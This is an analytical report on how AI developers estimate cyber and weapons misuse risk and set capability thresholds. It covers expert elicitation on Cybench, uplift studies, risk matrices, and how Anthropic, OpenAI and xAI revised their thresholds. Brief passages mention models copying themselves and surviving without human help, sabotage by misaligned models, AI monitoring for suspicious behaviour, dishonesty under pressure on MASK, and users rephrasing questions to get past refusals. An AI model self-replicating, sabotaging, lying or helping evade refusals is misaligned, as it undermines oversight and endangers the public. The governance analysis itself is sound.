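| Hardest puzzle the AI model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) |
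|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28%, 28%, 28% | 25.5%, 25.5% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 45%, 35%, 45% | 27%, 28% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 40%, 32%, 45% | 30%, 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 60%, 55%, 60% | 33%, 33% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% |

Murray and colleagues concluded that the AI models of the time raised the probability from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%. Individual experts' answers for the hardest puzzle ranged more widely, from 38% to 75%. These are 13 and 50 percentage points above the 25% baseline, so the experts' estimates of AI's effect differed almost fourfold.

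The two groups disagreed about what the puzzles showed. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that could solve hard technical problems would help them a great deal. Group B replied that each puzzle is an isolated problem, whereas real malware development involves many connected ones, and that few people know how to use a language model effectively for such work. A more accurate Cybench score would not have settled the disagreement, because both groups already assumed the same test performance.

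Some of the agreement within each group probably came from the discussion. On the easiest puzzle, one participant in Group B lowered their estimate from 75% to 30%. On the fourth puzzle, a member of Group A went from 40% to 55%, closer to the two colleagues who had both settled on 60%. The groups deliberated separately, so neither could influence the other's estimates. In a single group, the final answers might have agreed much more without being any more accurate.

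The table also shows that human solving time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Two members of Group A gave a lower probability for the third puzzle than for the second, although the fastest human team had taken about three times as long to solve the third. One of them explained that the third puzzle was more tedious but needed less creativity.

The study lists several weaknesses, including the small sample, the short time for deliberation and the order of the questions. Because the puzzles became steadily harder, some participants felt inclined to raise their estimate each time. The scenario was also too vague. Participants asked how well the company defended itself and how much time and AI skill the criminals had. Some may have assumed that the model could solve a puzzle every time, and others that it could do so only once.

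The percentages come from only five people, so they are too uncertain to guide a decision about a model. The pilot is more useful for showing that the experts disagreed about whether success at hacking puzzles carries over to real attacks. That question most needed research, and a developer that published only the average would have hidden it.

### Results for nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which SaferAI published in December 2025, is a much larger application of the method. It models the risk in nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Its indicators are Cybench and BountyBench, the latter a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards. No suitable benchmark existed for some parts of an attack, such as deceiving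 people, so the experts had to infer those abilities from technical tests.

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then revise them after a discussion. For the other scenarios, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human specialist checked the simulated answers for implausible values.

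In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 increased the expected harm. The largest increase was in amateur phishing, where the simulated experts thought that AI could already write convincing personal emails and gather information about victims. Expected harm was even higher for a hypothetical AI that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and no single quantity accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios.

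Estimated risk fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that the AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall came from the method. Some baseline estimates included a small chance of very high values, which raised their average. The simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges, so the average dropped even where the best guess barely changed.

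Human experts and experts simulated by the language model both estimated the ransomware scenario for small businesses, so comparing their answers shows how far the simulated experts can be trusted. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human answers on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower, by as much as 70%. These differences multiply, so the human estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated ones. If human experts would also have given higher estimates for the other eight scenarios, the results for those scenarios are too low.

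The human experts' answers also had problems. The experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, perhaps because a probability can't exceed 1 while the number of attackers has no upper limit. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline for the same quantity, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Experts whose answers were far from the group's average did not reliably give wider ranges, which suggests that some of them were overconfident.

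The baseline is also uncertain, because criminals don't publish their failures and victims often keep attacks quiet. The risk models assume that attackers can get around an AI developer's safeguards, and they leave out improvements in defence. The nine scenarios combined don't cover the total risk from cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures and suggest using them for comparisons, such as which defences to strengthen first. The method can't yet establish whether an AI model's risk is below a numerical tolerance.

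The mapping can also be used for models newer than those of 2025. Once experts have estimated what each level of performance implies, anyone can enter a newer model's results without consulting them again. This stops working once models solve the whole benchmark, because further improvement no longer changes the score.

### What studies of human uplift add

The disagreement in the Cybench pilot was about whether people could turn a model's technical ability into a successful attack. An uplift study, such as the threat simulations that the Frontier Model Forum describes, tests this directly by comparing the success rates of people who have the model and people who don't. The difference, called uplift, reflects whether users ask the right questions, notice the model's mistakes and carry out its advice, none of which a benchmark measures when the model works alone.

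An uplift study could test Group B's claim that few criminals know how to use AI well by comparing novices who have the model with novices who don't. High benchmark scores would be less worrying if the model hardly helped, but a large improvement would support Group A's estimates. Murray and colleagues therefore recommend uplift studies as a way to infer harm from test results in fewer steps.

Benchmarks remain in use because uplift studies have disadvantages. Uplift studies are slow and expensive, and each one covers a particular model, which a better one may soon replace. Some cannot be run at all. For example, researchers cannot recruit a state's best hackers and have them attack real espionage targets. Uplift studies also provide no direct evidence about models that don't exist yet, whereas experts can estimate what would follow if a future model solved harder benchmark tasks. Ziosi and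 colleagues report that assessments with representative numbers of human participants remain uncommon, and that developers often investigate uplift too little, including in cyber offence.

Even an excellent uplift study measures only one part of the risk. Murray and colleagues describe work by the researcher Luca Righetti that starts from a hypothetical result in which AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza. Righetti then estimates how much this would increase the probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist. That increase depends on how many people with that training would attempt an attack, whether they could obtain materials and release the pathogen, and how far it would spread. The study would replace a guess about ability with a measurement, but these other factors would still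 have to be estimated from other sources.

Uplift studies can also test how accurate experts' predictions are. SaferAI hopes to register predictions before such studies begin and compare them with the results. If experts repeatedly predicted more uplift than the studies found, developers would have reason to lower similar estimates.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

SaferAI examines a few scenarios in detail. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) gives up some of that detail to cover more kinds of harm. Probabilistic risk assessment is an established method in nuclear power and spaceflight, where engineers trace the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and estimate the probability of each. An AI model has no parts with known failure rates, so the adapted version starts from a broad list of the model's characteristics: its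 capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the areas of life it could affect.

Assessors imagine each characteristic in turn at its highest plausible level while the others stay the same. They then identify what harm would become possible and write out the chain of events leading from the model to that harm. They consider harm from dangerous capabilities as well as from poor performance at useful tasks. More thorough assessments also cover combinations of characteristics, such as knowledge of cybersecurity together with privileged access to a computer system.

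For each scenario, the assessors choose a severity level from 1 to 6 and a likelihood level from 0 to 8. Each likelihood level covers a range of odds. The highest runs from 1:1 to 1:10, and the lowest covers anything less likely than one in a trillion. To choose the likelihood level, the assessors break the scenario into steps. In a simple case, they multiply the probability that the capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that the misuse causes harm. A standard table then converts severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9.

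Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands because they consider exact probabilities misleading for unprecedented events. Two assessors who estimate 2% and 5% can record the same level and spend their time on larger disagreements. When assessors still differ after comparing their reasons, the method uses the highest well-supported estimate to guard against underestimating the risk.

The summary reports the highest risk level found for each group of characteristics, so that many mild scenarios can't dilute a severe one. However, this can understate the combined risk from several scenarios. If ten separate scenarios each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the same harm, the chance that at least one of them causes it is about 1 in 100, but the highest single estimate is still 1 in 1,000. A second output shows how many scenarios fall at each combination of severity and likelihood, so a careful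 reader could notice that the risks add up.

This approach is better suited to finding neglected dangers than to measuring a known one. It can combine evidence from benchmarks, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and expert judgment, and it covers harms that nobody has estimated in dollars. When the paper was published, the assessment spreadsheet was an early version in its first user tests, so the paper offers less evidence than SaferAI's about how assessors' answers vary in practice.

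### An invented example

The following example illustrates the calculation with invented numbers. Suppose criminals attempt 200 attacks of a certain kind each year. To succeed, they have to enter a company's network, develop malware that works there, and extract money. Without AI, these steps succeed with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, each assuming the earlier steps succeeded. An attempt therefore succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01. On average, two attacks succeed each year, and at $50 million each they cause $100 million of harm.

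A developer now tests a model on a hacking benchmark. Experts judge that the model would help only with the second step, and estimate how much it would help at four different scores:

| Model's score | Probability that the second step succeeds | Successful attacks a year | Harm a year | Harm added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.10 | 2 | $100 million | None |
| 20% | 0.12 | 2.4 | $120 million | $20 million |
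| 40% | 0.15 | 3 | $150 million | $50 million |
| 60% | 0.22 | 4.4 | $220 million | $120 million |
| 80% | 0.30 | 6 | $300 million | $200 million |

At a score of 80%, the model triples the number of successful attacks and adds $200 million of harm a year. The same improvement in score adds more harm at the top of the scale than at the bottom, because in this example the harder tasks on the benchmark are better evidence of real attacking ability. Moving from 20% to 40% adds $30 million, while moving from 60% to 80% adds $80 million.

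The benchmark supplied only the first column. Experts supplied the second, and the number of attacks, the other two probabilities and the cost of each attack also came from outside the test. If the model also led criminals to attempt 300 attacks instead of 200, harm at a score of 80% would be $450 million instead of $300 million, with no change in any test result.

The table shows the experts' pooled estimates, which hide how much the experts disagree. Suppose that at a score of 40%, individual estimates for the second step range from 0.11 to 0.25. The lowest estimate gives 2.2 successful attacks and $10 million of added harm, while the highest gives 5 successful attacks and $150 million.

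The highest estimate of the probability is a little over twice the lowest, but the highest estimate of the added harm is fifteen times the lowest. The calculation subtracts the baseline of $100 million of harm that would occur anyway, which the experts agree about, and leaves only the part they disagree about. A limit on marginal risk therefore requires more accurate estimates than a limit on total risk, at least where the model adds little to an existing danger.

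With the bands used in probabilistic risk assessment, the two experts would record the same level for the second step despite their disagreement, because 0.11 and 0.25 both fall in the top likelihood band. That band also includes 0.10, the probability without the model, and 0.30, the probability with a model that scores 80%. Assessors who recorded only the bands would therefore miss a tripling of successful attacks.

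### Are such numbers falsely precise?

In the example, the figure of $50 million of added harm rests on a few experts' opinions, though it looks like a measurement. Ziosi and colleagues describe the standard objection that scores can compress uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare different fields or allocate resources. A board that receives the number without the range may treat $50 million as clearly better than $60 million, even though the experts' estimates run from $10 million to $150 million.

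A company that is tempted to lower its estimate can also adjust many inputs, and the effects of small changes to several of them multiply. If a modeller lowered the number of attacks, the probability of success and the damage per attack by 20% each, the estimated harm would fall by almost half, though each change might look reasonable by itself.

SaferAI's *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* replies that companies can't avoid such estimates, because a capability threshold already implies one. Suppose one person objects that a model just below the threshold could contribute to more than a million deaths. Another answers that, with the planned safeguards, the chance of this is about 5%, which is acceptable. They have now stated a severity, a likelihood and a tolerance. The threshold already assumed all three, but nobody could challenge them while they were unstated.

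Published estimates also let researchers discover that they were wrong. Murray and colleagues point out that a prediction of a tenfold rise in damage fails if damage stays the same, whereas a prediction of a "significant" rise is hard to refute. Using one of their ransomware models, they predict that once AI has mastered BountyBench, each attacker will carry out many more attacks that both encrypt and steal a victim's data, and they expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to see.

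SaferAI cites nuclear power as a precedent. Early estimates of reactor risk were poor, but producing them led experts to publish their methods, accept outside criticism and improve their understanding of how reactors fail. The comparison is limited because reactor engineers could study components that stayed much the same for years, while AI models and the criminals who use them change quickly. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that when AI ability and attack statistics are both changing, it is hard to tell which model caused which change. There is even less evidence for checking estimates of a catastrophe that has never happened. The absence of recent biological attacks puts an upper limit on the current risk, but it can't show whether a new model has doubled a very small probability.

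Part of the dispute is about what the numbers mean. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* explains that a subjective probability expresses an assessor's belief given the available knowledge.

That 2026 paper also describes the practice of reporting how strong the knowledge behind a probability is, so that decision-makers can judge whether to act on it or gather more data. A 15% estimate based on hundreds of recorded attacks justifies more confidence than a 15% estimate based on five people's reading of a puzzle.

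Asking more people reduces only some of the uncertainty. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated how likely each AI risk was to cause different severities of harm over five years. One unusual opinion affects the result much less in a panel of that size than among the five people in the Cybench pilot. A large panel also lets readers see a distribution instead of a single figure. But if no expert knows how test performance carries over to real attacks, a larger panel will produce a more stable average without supplying that knowledge.

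The objection is therefore a strong argument against giving a single figure or basing decisions on small differences between estimates. It is a weak argument for publishing no estimate, because the developer must still decide whether to release the model and will rely on some belief about the risk. In the example, with a range of $10 million to $150 million, the developer could clear the model if the tolerance for added harm were $500 million a year and reject it if the tolerance were $5 million. If the tolerance were $50 million, the decision would depend on which expert's estimate the developer used, and it would have to explain whose it had chosen and why.

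## Choosing a capability threshold and giving reasons for it

If the developer in the invented example sets its tolerance at $50 million of added harm a year and relies on the experts' pooled estimates, it can calculate where its capability threshold should be. Developers rarely choose thresholds this way. Most describe a dangerous ability in words, and a few have set a limit on a benchmark score or a warning level below the level they want to avoid.

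### Working back from the tolerance

Each successful attack in the example costs $50 million, so the tolerance allows three successful attacks a year instead of two. Criminals make 200 attempts, and the first and third steps succeed with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2. If the second step succeeds with probability *p*, the number of successful attacks is 200 × 0.5 × *p* × 0.2, or 20*p*. Three attacks a year therefore correspond to *p* = 0.15. The experts expected that probability from a model scoring 40% on the hacking benchmark, so that score is the threshold.

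The developer may still release a stronger model if its safeguards are good enough. At a score of 80% there would be six successful attacks a year, four more than without the model. The tolerance allows only one of those four, so the safeguards must prevent the other three. In general, the share of added attacks to prevent is 1 minus the tolerance divided by the added harm:

| Model's score | Added harm without safeguards | Share of added attacks that safeguards must prevent |
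|---|---|---|
| 20% | $20 million | None |
| 40% | $50 million | None |
| 60% | $120 million | 58% |
| 80% | $200 million | 75% |

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends this approach. It pairs each key risk indicator (such as the benchmark score) with a key control indicator, a measure of how well safeguards work (such as the share of attacks prevented). Each pair forms an if-then rule. For example, if a model scores 80%, its safeguards must stop 75% of the added attacks. Once a developer has set any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold, the risk model determines the third.

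For instance, if the best available safeguards prevented only half of the added attacks, the model could add two attacks before safeguards and still meet the tolerance. The second step could then reach 0.20, which corresponds to a score of about 54% if the experts' curve is straight between 40% and 60%. Campos and colleagues expect this to be usual for the gravest risks, because few effective safeguards exist for them and the main thing the developer can adjust is how capable its models become. If the developer cannot reach the required level of control, they want it to pause development.

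The same relationship lets us calculate a tolerance that a company has not stated. If a company releases the 80% model with safeguards that stop half of the added attacks, then whatever is written in its policy, it has accepted $100 million of added harm a year.

A developer can do nearly all of this work before training the model, leaving only the measurements and an open-ended search for unforeseen dangers for later. Campos and colleagues recommend starting early mainly to avoid delaying releases, but doing so also keeps the developer from choosing the threshold after seeing the test results.

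A derived threshold is only as reliable as the estimates behind it. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts which hacking task an AI model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of deploying malware in an S&P 500 company by 10 percentage points. The experts in the Cybench pilot answered almost exactly this question. Group A's estimates had risen by 10 points at the second-easiest puzzle, while Group B's didn't rise that much until the hardest. A developer could therefore have set its threshold near the bottom of the benchmark or at the top, depending on which group's estimates it used.

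The scope of the tolerance matters as much. If the $50 million were split equally among five kinds of attack, each would get $10 million, and the second step in the example could rise only to 0.11. A model scoring 20% would already exceed that limit.

### Describing the ability in words

Anthropic's first policy specified its tests in advance. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company stopped doing this in October 2024 because predefined tests might miss new dangers or be stricter than the real threshold required. The best tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one. The current policy states that Anthropic cannot give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, so it describes the capability that defines each threshold and leaves the choice of tests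 open.

The threshold for non-novel weapons covers AI systems that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them. The weapons must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". The threshold specifies the user and the task well enough to design an experiment, but the policy again does not define "significantly". In the invented example, it could mean a rise from 0.10 to 0.12 or from 0.10 to 0.20.

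Anthropic worded its threshold for novel weapons more tightly. A model reaches it if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. According to the footnotes, the user is a realistic team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes, which without the model would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19.

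This resembles the bottleneck assessments in the Frontier Model Forum's account of industry practice. If expertise is the real obstacle, the threshold is well placed and fairly easy to interpret. But both approaches can miss a model that replaces no one but makes existing specialists much faster, or helps a state programme that already employs them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, thezvi calls the substitution of experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that path.

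Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has two alternative conditions. One is that its models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. A model that did nearly all of their work but still needed a few of them would not qualify. The other condition is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, and it has several parts:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate. It compares the pace with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
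- It must be plausible that the automation of research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

Doubling the rate of progress is much harder than it sounds. In Anthropic's illustration, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in an ordinary year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that rate means fitting two years' progress, an 81-fold gain, into one year. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient that year, which would ordinarily take three years.

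Researchers would have to speed up by even more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple economic model in which progress on algorithms depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. Tripling the pace with the same computing power then takes nine times the labour, because the effect of labour grows only with its square root. Cotra's estimate starts at four to nine times and rises to perhaps ten times after some months, because the easiest discoveries are made first and later ones take more work. She stresses that the figure is very uncertain. Still, a company could make its researchers several times more productive without reaching the threshold.

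The words "or expect", however, let Anthropic act before the acceleration appears in its measurements. Benchmark trends lag behind the research that produces them, so a company that waited for a clear doubling would respond late. Anthropic used this wording in November 2026, when it told investors that it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that outsiders could not check the forecast. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

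OpenAI also describes abilities in words, but sorts them into two levels. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and one with Critical capability could open new routes. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

| Domain | High | Critical |
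|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or plans and executes new kinds of attack on such targets |
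| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or delivers a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

The distinction between worsening an existing danger and creating a new one gives OpenAI a reason to have two levels and to require more at the upper one. But "meaningful" in OpenAI's wording doesn't specify how much help is enough, and neither does "significantly" in Anthropic's.

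Unlike a score threshold, a verbal description of a dangerous ability remains usable after models have mastered every existing test of it. It also allows for evidence that no benchmark can supply, such as an expert's experience of working with the model. But deciding whether a model meets the description requires more judgment. In February 2026, when Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for AI research, it acknowledged that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

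### Limits on a benchmark score

A numerical limit removes that discretion. In August 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published a risk management framework that set two. A model could be released only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons and gave dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to say things they do not believe.

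Anyone with the questions and access to the model can check whether it meets limits like these, and a company cannot easily reinterpret them after seeing the result. But xAI did not derive either number from an estimate of harm. The framework did not explain why 1 in 20 was acceptable and 1 in 10 was not, or how much more dangerous a model that lies 51% of the time under pressure is than one that lies 49% of the time.

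Both limits also measure a model's behavior but not its capability. In Campos and colleagues' terms, the refusal limit is a control threshold without a matching risk threshold. A weak model that answers 1 in 20 dangerous questions may do no harm, but a model with expert knowledge could do a great deal at the same refusal rate. In the table for the invented example, safeguards that stop 58% of the added attacks are sufficient at a score of 60% but insufficient at 80%.

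A fixed rate is even harder to interpret because users can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who rephrased a question 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. This figure is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and getting an answer is not the same as having a weapon. But a developer would need a calculation like this before it could say what a limit of 1 in 20 protects against.

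A benchmark limit can be well founded. In Campos and colleagues' scheme, experts choose tasks because success at them would imply a stated rise in risk, so the score is linked to risk from the start. The 40% in the invented example is also a benchmark limit, but unlike with xAI's, a critic can dispute the number of attacks, the experts' estimates or the tolerance, and recalculate the result.

### Warning lines

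A single threshold gives a developer no time to prepare. If safeguards take months to build and a model reaches the threshold unexpectedly, the developer must either delay the release or release the model without them. The 2025 framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the safety organisation Concordia AI therefore uses two lines. The red line marks a level of risk that the developer must not accept, and the yellow line below it is an early warning. Models below the yellow line may go into routine use with monitoring. Between the lines, the developer must strengthen safeguards and control who has access. Above the red line, the developer must suspend development or deployment.

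The developer also needs to justify the distance between the lines. Suppose the best models in the invented example gain five points a month on the benchmark, the developer tests once a month, and new safeguards take two months to install. A model's score could rise by 15 points in the three months between one test and the safeguards being ready. The warning line should therefore be no higher than 25%, before any allowance for error in the score. If models start gaining ten points a month, the line has to drop to 10%.

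Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold buffer in scaling between the tests and the dangerous capability. A year later, Anthropic reported that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not predict buffers with confidence. It replaced the figure with a general requirement to estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect performance. The change accurately reflected the state of the science, but it removed the only part of the rule that an outsider could have checked.

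The same revision turned one of Anthropic's thresholds into a warning level. The company had planned to raise its safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without human help. It came to believe that this ability, at the level it had specified, did not require the stronger safeguards, so reaching that level would instead lead to more tests and faster preparation.

The current threshold for automated research also works partly in this way. Reaching it does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to respond with measures such as keeping detailed logs of all critical AI development and having AI systems search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or other AI systems. It must also obtain an outside review if its risk report is heavily redacted. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls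 the threshold an "early warning threshold" and judges it plausible that models had reached it while the risk of catastrophe was still low.

A yellow warning line can lose its effect if every new model falls between it and the red line. The developer gets used to operating there and stops treating the yellow line as a reason to do anything unusual. It may also never have worked out the red line in detail, because no model has reached it. As a partial remedy for its own research threshold, Anthropic suggests adding earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and that trigger milder versions of the same measures. Developers would find it harder to get used to several small steps with definite consequences than to one wide zone.

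### Does the same tier mean the same risk?

OpenAI gives the same label, High, to a model that helps novices make a known biological weapon and to one that helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a good engineer would. The first could contribute to deaths soon after release, while the second is dangerous only indirectly, because of what it may lead to. Both trigger a requirement for safeguards, but the definitions don't show that they carry a similar amount of risk.

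OpenAI uses one definition of severe harm for every domain, namely death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. This sets a common minimum for severity but not for likelihood, and two equally severe dangers can differ a thousandfold in likelihood. The minimum also involves a value judgment. If the two kinds of harm are treated as equivalent, one death or grave injury equates to very roughly $100 million, though OpenAI may not have intended this.

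Campos and colleagues would let the unit vary by domain, with economic damage for cyber risks and casualties for biological ones. That makes each estimate easier but gives up a common unit that people could use to check whether a company treats one domain more leniently. Limits on the probability of a described scenario are no easier to compare. They give the example of a 10% yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Whether a 1% chance of a biological attack would be a stricter limit depends on how bad each event would be.

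Anthropic no longer sorts capabilities into tiers. Its early policies grouped them into numbered safety levels, but in 2025 it stopped defining the next level in advance, arguing that capability thresholds do not naturally fall into such groups. In its current policy, the numbers refer only to safeguards already in place. Each threshold now has its own description and response, so readers have no reason to assume that any two are equivalent, but this format also doesn't show which danger Anthropic treats more strictly.

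Comparisons between companies are even harder, because thresholds with similar descriptions use different baselines and scales of harm. For help with biological weapons, OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's example baseline for novel weapons is a world with the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold concerns events on the scale of COVID-19, which killed millions of people, whereas OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people.

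The gap is widest for AI research. Anthropic's acceleration condition is a doubling of the pace of progress, while the speed part of OpenAI's Critical level requires five times the 2024 pace. Under the simplified assumptions above, with computing power growing as before, doubling the pace takes about nine times the research labour, and a fivefold increase takes about 81 times. The assumptions are too crude to treat the second figure as a forecast, and OpenAI's High level applies much earlier. Still, two companies could be in the same position even if only one has reached its top threshold for AI research.

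Regulators who want comparable tiers could ask companies to report the same four things for each threshold: the baseline year, the type of user, the severity of the harm and the estimated change in its probability. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish most of the first three, but not the change in probability. Without that estimate, regulators cannot tell from the other three whether one threshold is stricter than another.

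### Changing a threshold as models approach it

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the company's models up to 15 July. Its introduction lists two thresholds that Anthropic had changed since its previous report. The company revised the threshold for novel weapons on 26 May, and the one for automated research on 2 April and again on 8 July, a week before the end of the period the report covers.

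A model previously met the weapons threshold if it could "significantly help" with novel weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Under the new wording, a model meets the threshold only if it can substitute for scarce experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's models may provide significant help but do not meet the new threshold, so the new wording may be why they fall below it. In its changelog, Anthropic explains only that the new version will "better track the threat model of concern".

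Anthropic explained the research threshold more fully. The February version referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. In April, Anthropic noted that readers could take this to mean either that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers had become twice as productive. It chose the first meaning, which fits the original wording better, and said that the substance had not significantly changed. But doubling the rate of progress may take several times the labour, so the choice made a large practical difference to anyone who had understood the threshold in the second way.

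The July revision addressed a less obvious case, in which progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI because the easy discoveries had run out, but AI tools kept it at the usual pace. AI would have doubled the rate of progress relative to a world without it, but no acceleration would be visible. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because it wants to detect the start of a process in which AI improvements speed up further AI improvements. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

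The reasoning is coherent, but it doesn't cover the case where AI systems do a large share of the company's research without progress accelerating. Some of the measures that the threshold triggers, such as checking AI systems for suspicious behaviour, would still be useful in that case.

An earlier change concerned the threshold Anthropic had from March 2025 for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out this capability with confidence. Two weeks later it rewrote the policy, and the current version has no such threshold. At first sight this looks worse than the later change, but the company had already promised to report on the danger of sabotage by every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, much as crossing the threshold would have required. The new policy also has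 a separate threshold for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, which addresses that danger more directly.

Safeguard requirements can shift in the same way. On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating its next level of security, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that level had to withstand. It argued that the weapons danger came more from large numbers of people getting around a model's restrictions than from a few employees who might steal the model. In terms of paired indicators, Anthropic lowered the control threshold and left the risk threshold unchanged.

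There is a good case that such changes reflect learning. Developers wrote the first thresholds before any model came near them, when nobody had to decide what "significantly help" meant in practice. Ambiguities emerge when a real model meets a threshold on one reading but not on another, so revisions would probably cluster around that time even at a scrupulous company. Some of Anthropic's revisions also added constraints, including the threshold for AI research in 2024 and one for help to state weapons programmes in 2025. Four months after the July wording, the company declared that it had met the research threshold, which it would hardly have done if it had been rewriting the rule only to avoid crossing it. However, the declaration had less serious consequences for the company than it would have had under the old policy, when Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy dangerous models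 without adequate safeguards.

The opposing case is that the company has an incentive to loosen the threshold, because it wants to release the model, and it also interprets the threshold, proposes the change and judges whether the reason is good enough. When it has a valuable model to release, it will notice arguments for loosening more easily than arguments for tightening. Other people may also have relied on the old wording. A commenter on *responsible scaling policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying that the policy was an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

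thezvi now expects companies to modify or ignore a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to act as if a model had crossed one when it is obviously dangerous but technically below the line. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made mostly good release decisions. His objection is that a commitment which gives way whenever its author thinks the case should not count provides no protection against rationalisation. He would have companies honour a threshold and bear some real costs even when it seems foolish in hindsight. Yet he accepts that companies must sometimes be able to loosen a rule, since otherwise they would never write a strict one. His demand is for a much higher bar, especially when a model is about to cross the line.

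A dated log helps outsiders judge whether a revision meets that standard. Anthropic's log dates each version and summarizes the reasons for it, and the company has published marked-up comparisons for its revisions since the February rewrite. Its archive of safety goals is also a good model. For each completed goal, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the original wording, the target date, and the dates on which the company set the goal, met it, and removed it from the current list.

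The policy log doesn't record what Anthropic knew about its models when it made each change. Revising the weapons threshold looks like learning if the company did it before it had test results for the models concerned, but it needs a much stronger defence if the company already knew that a model would cross the old threshold. Each entry could state which models were in testing at the time, what their results were, and whether they would have crossed the threshold under the old wording.

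A company can limit the effect of a late revision by making commitments in advance. Anthropic's board must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the company need not publish a new version before the day it takes effect. It could promise a notice period, or promise to apply a looser threshold only to models whose training begins after the change. It could also rate each model under both the old and new wordings for a year. Any of these would sometimes hold back a harmless model, a drawback of the kind thezvi thinks companies should accept.

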